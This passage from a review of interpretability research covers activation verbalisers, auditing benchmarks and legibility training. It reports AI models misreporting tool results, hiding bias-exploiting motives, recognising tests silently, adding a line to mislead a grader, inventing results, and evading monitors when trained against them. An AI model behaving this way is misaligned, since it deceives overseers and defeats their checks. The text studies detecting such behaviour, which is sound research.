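The model attends only to earlier text, so the word "vodka", which comes after "next", could not have affected the activation at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. A sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". The verbaliser started as an early snapshot of the same model, so it might have associated the message with Russian by itself. The feature is therefore important supporting evidence, because it comes from a simple calculation on the target model's activations.

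The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer the user's "real" language from small clues and answer in it. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more strongly, but finding them confirmed a specific prediction without relying on the verbaliser.

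The descriptions supplied the word "Russian", but the researchers had to think of the translation error themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) questions whether they needed the descriptions. Its researchers gave two older Claude models a summary of the behaviour, without the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. The translation error was among the first three guesses in all ten of Opus 4.1's attempts and in six of Opus 4.5's ten. Both models finished training before the NLA paper came out, so they can't have memorised the answer. However, the people who wrote the summaries knew the answer, which may have made guessing easier. The early mentions of Russian also gave the researchers a reason to check one explanation before others, which a list of guesses doesn't provide.

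### A misreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The two published accounts of this case differ in their order of events. According to Anthropic's card, the researchers first found sparse-autoencoder features related to deception, which made them wonder whether the model was lying on purpose. They then computed an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result, but a feature for "ends in 91" had more influence, and it had become active while the model was still reading the problem. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. The card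 introduces the descriptions only after this analysis.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the descriptions instead and use the graph to confirm them. They offer the case as an example of how to work, with descriptions providing quick hypotheses and slower methods testing them. If the card gives the real order of the steps, the case shows that descriptions can agree with the results of a more direct method, but not that they led anyone to the explanation.

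The descriptions did add information about what happened after the model gave its answer. At the token after "491", one description mentioned "a subtly wrong answer" and another mentioned a deceptive response. Earlier descriptions contained nothing similar, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. In a separate check, they had the model write the user's next message, and it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The phrase "a subtly wrong answer" was still inaccurate, because 491 was the right answer to the problem and only the report of the tool's output was false.

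### Unspoken awareness of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, it didn't blackmail him or mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Searching a dataset can't confirm what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether descriptions mention tests more often when the model has more reason to suspect one.

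For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A grading model classified each description by whether it referred to a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not, since it only describes what the question looks like. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97% of them. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Another grading model recorded whether the target model's own text mentioned a test.

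Anthropic compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. On 10 of them, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for conversations on claude.ai. The 5% threshold is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use of Claude Code.

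The researchers also changed the activations directly. They took the difference between activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations from a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations made more transcripts count as aware on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made fewer count. The decrease is more informative than the increase, which is unsurprising because the researchers had added what the verbaliser was supposed to detect. The mentions of tests that subtraction removed had occurred without any intervention.

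Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. As Šekrst and Geld objected, the activations might represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being in a test.

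Results from the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Anthropic's system card, make it plausible that a model can recognise an evaluation without saying so. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time. Asking a model takes far fewer resources than training an NLA, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer descriptions because a question may lead the model to combine clues it had not combined before, and because a deceptive model could lie.

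The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because they depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. Suppose 1% of the possible descriptions of a transcript mention a test. If the descriptions were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would mention it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With 10 descriptions the chance would be about 10%, and with 200 about 87%. A figure of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a 26% probability to being in a test, and it isn't a reliable measure of how often the model recognises a test. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the passage that mentions it. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a passage did not mention a test.

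### The search for a hidden motive

Researchers know what an audit of a model organism should find because they trained the behaviour into it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, from scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate to scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An auditor succeeds only by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting biases in reward models, not just by noticing a behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes.

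Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. It could talk to the model in every condition, and in some it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. When it couldn't search the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, requested descriptions of the model's activations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

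The NLA also helped when the agent could search all the training data. When the agent could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. These agents did better than those with all the data, which spent most of their time searching the later stages. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. An earlier study had succeeded with one trained on the model organism's own data, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the autoencoders and the NLA on general data.

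An auditor that wins 15% of the time misses the motive in most attempts. Earlier work also helped the researchers choose the layer, because it had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs at a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

The winning phrases may also have come from the verbaliser rather than the model organism. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model organism, so it had learned about the invented study too. It could have recovered "chocolate" from an activation and added the connection to reward models itself. The source makes no difference to the auditor, since both models contain the secret. But this uncertainty makes the description weaker evidence that the model organism was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

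### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would this change your answer?* tests the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody planted. Adam Karvonen, who led the original work on activation oracles, wrote it with three researchers who had helped develop both oracles and NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

The CHIVE pipeline collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, which showed that the original names had misled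 the model.

The pipeline turns these experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if by at most 15. The pipeline discards results in between, along with edits that altered several things at once. The edit to randomNum reduced the error rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about it counts as true. The false claims come from other explanations the agent chose to test, so they are not obviously wrong.

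A second AI agent, the predictor, reads a transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can't edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. In some conditions it can use one interpretability tool up to five times. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

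| Predictor | Transcript only | With an oracle | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar, and allowing more tool calls or more token positions made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the prompts and adjust the settings for each tool overnight, but the results did not improve.

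The tools did influence the predictors' answers. With an NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The claim was that changing this default would change the channel Gemma looked up, which was true. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and lowered its probability for the claim from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot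 generate text. The claim was that asking for replies in natural language would change the recommendation. None of the descriptions mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

Descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of the 479 true claims had a description stating that one caused the other. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to predictions made from the transcript alone improved the score by only 0.001, so most of the information in them was already in the transcript.

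### Finding a concept and finding a cause

These results are easier to reconcile with the successful audits given what the investigator had to find. In the audits, it was often a concept missing from the prompt, such as a hidden word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, for Taboo models, the hidden word keeps appearing in descriptions of unrelated text, so an auditor can notice it without knowing what to look for. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the parameter name "max", which a description would probably mention whether or not it mattered. *Would this change your answer?* offers this explanation for its own result.

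Natural training can also leave concepts that stand out in descriptions. In an example from Anthropic's card, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 about animal welfare in the format of a published experiment on deception. Neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned Jones Foods, the fictional company in that experiment, but several descriptions did. An early snapshot of the model had sometimes mentioned the company in its reasoning on the same prompt, which supports the descriptions. In the case of the Russian replies, too, the revealing concept came from training rather than from the message.

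Identifying a concept and identifying a cause also require different kinds of evidence. An activation comes from one run of a model, while a claim about a cause is a comparison between that run and one in which something is different. Bazzani and Mossing built one test for concepts and another for causes. In the test for causes, called the hint test, a judge decides whether a misplaced black square caused Qwen3-8B's wrong quiz answer. The test covers 438 mistakes that the square caused and 438 that it did not. Even with 48 labelled descriptions as examples, a judge given descriptions of the square did not clearly do better when the NLA improved.

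In their fabrication test, the researchers looked for a concept. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that were impossible because a tool was broken or information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented the missing detail without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", and the judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without fabrication. This suggests that Qwen sometimes represented its answer as made up. However, the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare NLAs. The two tests are therefore consistent with the distinction between concepts and causes but do not establish it.

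The CHIVE result also leaves some uses of descriptions untested. It covers only causes that a prompt edit can reveal, so its claims could not have included the translation error in Opus 4.6's training data. Because the predictor receives a ready-made hypothesis, the benchmark can't show whether descriptions help an investigator think of one. *Would this change your answer?* argues that investigators seldom need this help, since a strong model can usually guess an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 attempts, which makes choosing between the guesses the harder task.

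Prompt edits are the better method when they can settle a question. A complete CHIVE investigation for the benchmark cost about $1.90 in model fees and measured the effect directly. Descriptions would be more valuable for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour. But descriptions showed no benefit on easier questions, which is a reason to be cautious about them on these harder ones, where nobody can measure how often the descriptions are right.

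### Later audits and who does the checking

Anthropic has continued to use descriptions of activations in its audits. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported descriptions that characterised the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic also reported that the internal states of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, showed awareness of wrongdoing during some reckless actions.

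Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a more systematic procedure. A Claude model with an NLA reads transcripts that automated monitoring has flagged and looks for places where the NLA's descriptions differ from what the target model wrote. Claude then groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups. The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat the model represented as important and acting as though a user had given permission when they had not. Anthropic did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

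In one example, the model had no way to run code but wrote that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone shows that this was false. The descriptions also suggested that the model represented the result as invented, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. The card doesn't report how often reviewers found that a description had misled the investigator, so readers can't judge from it how reliable the procedure is.

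AI models now do most of the reading and much of the checking in these studies. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to NLAs, because the verbaliser, the investigator and the grader can all be versions of Claude. In the hidden-motive study, however, two researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs.

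An AI investigator can also reach the right answer without using its evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 work out what parts of language models do in six tasks that people had already studied. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but it had apparently memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. The published explanations were not always reliable either. Researchers had labelled one attention component as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guarded against memorisation by choosing an auditor, Sonnet 4.6, that did not know about the paper introducing the model organism.

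Very few studies have looked at people using descriptions, and there appears to be no published experiment comparing how well people investigate a model when one group has descriptions and another doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read descriptions in the case studies, but they had developed the method themselves and had no comparison group. Results from AI agents are a poor substitute, because the same NLA barely changed Opus's overall score on the CHIVE benchmark but made Gemini's much worse.

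## Training a model so that its internal states can be read

Verbalisers describe models that are already trained. Developers could instead train a model so that its internal states are easier to read. Lage and colleagues' search for a readable decision tree needed only ten rounds of questions to people, but training a large language model takes many thousands of updates, and no user study could score each one. A measure that a computer can calculate has to replace human judgements, and it will capture only part of what people need to understand the model.

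### Keeping chosen facts readable

After finding that an NLA's reconstructions depended on very few of its specific claims, Dingeto tried training the target model instead of the verbaliser. The method is called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It adds linear heads, which are small classifiers that predict chosen facts from the activations at one layer. Fitting an ordinary probe leaves the target model unchanged, but the errors of these heads also change the target model's weights. Training minimises

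L_LM(θ) + w × L_head(h(θ), y)

where θ stands for the target model's weights, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, h(θ) is the activation, y is the list of facts the heads should recover, L_head is their error, and w sets how much that error counts.

Suppose one setting of the weights has a prediction loss of 3.000 and a head loss of 0.60, and another has 3.010 and 0.10. With w = 0.1, the totals are 3.060 and 3.020. Training will move towards the second setting, which predicts text slightly worse but makes the facts much easier to read.

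Dingeto tested this by further training Pythia-160M, a small language model. The heads had to detect which words from a list of common ones had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Since the heads and the model could have adapted to each other, Dingeto measured the result with new probes fitted after training. The probe score below is the chance that a probe ranks a text containing a given word above a text without it.

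| Words on the list | Rise in prediction loss (nats) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

A rise of 0.010 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, though the 95% interval (−0.015 to +0.034) includes no change. With 512 words, the probability falls by 13% to 18%. The activations have only 768 numbers, so the model probably lost other information to make room.

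The new probes also exposed a failure in an early version with 512 words, where the heads reached a low loss but the probes could read nothing. Most words are absent from most passages, so the heads had reached that loss by always predicting "absent". Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present solved the problem.

### From readable activations to true descriptions

Dingeto then trained a new verbaliser and reconstructor on the altered model. Of the words that the verbaliser said were in the text, 44% to 46% were, compared with at most 6% for a model trained without the heads. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time, so the activations contained information that the verbaliser did not express. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth brought the verbaliser up to the probe's accuracy.

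The results were much better for the small model trained on template stories. New verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes did not appear in any run. Each story contained only a few facts, drawn from short lists, so the stories were far easier to describe than ordinary text.

Because the verbaliser remained unreliable, Dingeto used a probe to check its claims. The probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. It caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. When Dingeto inserted false words that hardly changed the reconstruction score, the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. A reader can therefore compare these words in the description with evidence from the activation.

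RECAP's protection covers only facts chosen beforehand. For the next 64 most frequent words, which the heads had not covered, RECAP gave the probe no advantage. The information also fades when training continues without the heads. After 250 steps, the probe score had dropped from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of the ordinary model. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved part of the benefit.

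As with any probe, success here shows only that the model has stored a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Removing most of a model's connections

Unlike heads, a constraint on the network's structure does not require a list of facts, because it limits all of the model's computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

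The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it while every other part was fixed at its own average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on it.

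The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer produces two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Gao and colleagues call the size of a circuit "only a proxy" for interpretability. To check whether people could understand the circuits, they chose three that looked simple and spent about a day studying each. This was a check by the models' builders rather than a user study, and it had no comparison group.

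The researchers did use their account of one circuit to correctly predict an error that nobody had yet observed, which is good evidence that the account is faithful. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

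Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

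*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a separate explanation of each weight in the same kind of model. It reports finding one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

### Bottlenecks and units that act like logical rules

Two designs from July 2026 try to constrain the model more efficiently. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) restricts activations instead of weights. Before each MLP, the model has to express its activation using a few features from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only those features. A sparse autoencoder also expresses activations using a few dictionary features, but it is applied to a finished model, which might not use those features itself.

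Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when it is needed. Every direction has length 1. With d numbers per activation, the overlap between any two directions, measured by their inner product, is at most

2/√d + 1/d

For the larger model, d is 2,048 and the limit is about 0.045, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The features therefore interfere with one another very little, but nobody chose their directions to match human concepts, and low interference doesn't show whether they do.

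Training a model of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. It needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach roughly the prediction loss that the ordinary model reached with 3 billion. It then did about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 38.5% and the ordinary model scored 37.0%. Mack and colleagues report that its features were at least as good as those of sparse autoencoders for detecting concepts, and better for steering the model. These computed measures don't show how well people can use the features.

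In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) builds simple logic into the network. Each pair of units in an MLP computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, which act as detectors. The layer combines them as A × B, which is high when both values are high, and A × (1 − B), which is high when A is high and B is low. A value of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, so training adds a penalty proportional to v(1 − v) for each value v. The penalty is zero when v is 0 or 1 and highest when v is 0.5.

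On its own, the penalty made many units useless. Its average over different inputs is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the unit's average value. Take a working detector that gives 0.9 for the fifth of inputs that contain its concept and 0.1 for the rest. Its average penalty is 0.09. A unit that gives 0.01 for every input has a penalty of about 0.01, so training prefers it, even though its value carries no information about the input. Oskin fixed this by requiring each unit's value to vary by a minimum amount.

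In the final model, 78% of the MLP detectors and 50% of the corresponding attention values were both decisive and responsive to the input, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one. Edits to its units also had fewer side effects than edits to ordinary neurons. But the percentages were calculated with a formula, not from people's attempts to understand the units, and a unit can meet the criteria without having a meaning anyone can identify. Only about half of the MLP detectors had outputs that matched a recognisable group of words, and the rest tended to involve abstract concepts.

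### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write output that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

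The researchers replaced the human reader with a verifier, a language model trained with about a thousandth of the compute. In each round, the verifier learns to recognise correct solutions. The larger model, called the prover, is then instructed to write a solution that the verifier will accept as correct. In the helpful role the solution should be correct, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong. The next verifier also trains on some of these solutions, so it is less likely to accept the same mistakes.

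In the helpful role, the prover earns a positive reward only if its solution is correct and the verifier scores it above the average for that problem. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.8. Any solution that scores below average earns −1, even if it is correct.

Unlike the structural methods, this one was properly tested with people. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid workers to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. The workers became faster and more accurate with solutions from later rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, although the prover now solved many more problems. The prover kept about half of the improvement that training for correctness alone would have brought, and the researchers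 call the lost half a "legibility tax".

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them. On 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They did not test the solutions on people, so it is uncertain whether the rewriting also helps human readers.

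A translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was for about 43% of these problems. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, which is a much weaker standard than accurately describing how the solver found that answer. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction, since a legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is correct regardless of the computation that produced it. This may be enough for a maths problem, but not for a reader who wants to know what the model was trying to do.

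### Predicting the effect of changes to a prompt

An experiment can also replace a human judge. *Would this change your answer?* used CHIVE's prompt edits to train models to predict their own behaviour. A model receives one of its own conversations and learns to answer a follow-up yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what it did. The correct answer comes from making the edit and running the model again, so it doesn't depend on how reasonable anyone finds the prediction.

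The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They then tested whether the training carried over to questions about the influence of hints, which it had not targeted. In one test, users asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. In another, a quiz question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether they would have answered differently without the opinion or hint. The table shows how often they said yes.

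| Who made the prediction | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Quiz hint mattered | Quiz hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
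| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said yes and Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said no, so their answers were of little use. Training helped both, but unevenly. Qwen3-8B became better than Opus at recognising the influence of an opinion, but it still reported that the quiz hint had an influence in about half of the cases where the hint had made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B still said yes too rarely, although its probabilities separated the cases better than its answers did.

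The training also carried over to new CHIVE investigations, including ones based on conversations from an automated tool that looks for risky behaviour. There, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. It is therefore unclear whether they used any privileged information about themselves or had just learned how they tend to behave.

To test whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions about Qwen, and then on the same questions about Llama. Neither model was better than the other at predicting its own behaviour. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found that the same two models did predict themselves better in a task involving hints, so the question isn't settled. But the new results give no reason to think that this training makes a model's internal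 states more accessible.

A yes-or-no answer also can't reveal a cause that the questioner hasn't thought of. The researchers therefore also trained the models to write full explanations, using explanations from CHIVE's investigators. On the hint tests, where a model must say whether a hint influenced it, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68% but did not help the smaller one. The training could reward a model for repeating a plausible mistake, because experiments had verified the outcome of each edit but not every statement in the investigators' explanations.

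### Rewarding readability or approval

Suppose reviewers can't tell which explanations are true, and they approve 90% of neat ones and 60% of complicated ones. If a model's true reasons are complicated, a neat false explanation will earn more approval than an accurate one. Training for approval therefore rewards neatness, even if nobody intends this, and rewards accuracy only if reviewers can notice the difference.

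Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for convincing a verifier trained to recognise correct solutions, whether or not the prover's answer was right. With enough training, the share of correct solutions fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the prover's mistakes usually delayed this decline, and with some verifiers it did not happen during the whole run. In a small pilot study, which the researchers say may have been flawed, this training did not make the solutions significantly easier for people to judge.

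The risk is greater when the reward changes the target model and not just a description of it. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, the detections might stop because the model had become honest or because the probe no longer worked, and the training score would be the same either way. Dingeto cites research in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning led to misbehaviour that was harder to see, rather than to honesty. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look acceptable could make the model more likely to conceal its intentions. This is one reason they suggest leaving the working alone and training a separate translator.

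RECAP's heads are safer in this respect because their reward depends on whether a word occurred in the text, not on whether the activation looks harmless. The heads that always predicted "absent" showed that a separate test is still necessary. Kirchner and colleagues could penalise convincing mistakes only because they knew the answer to every maths problem. Without known answers about a model's intentions, a reward for explaining them would depend largely on how convincing the explanation seemed.
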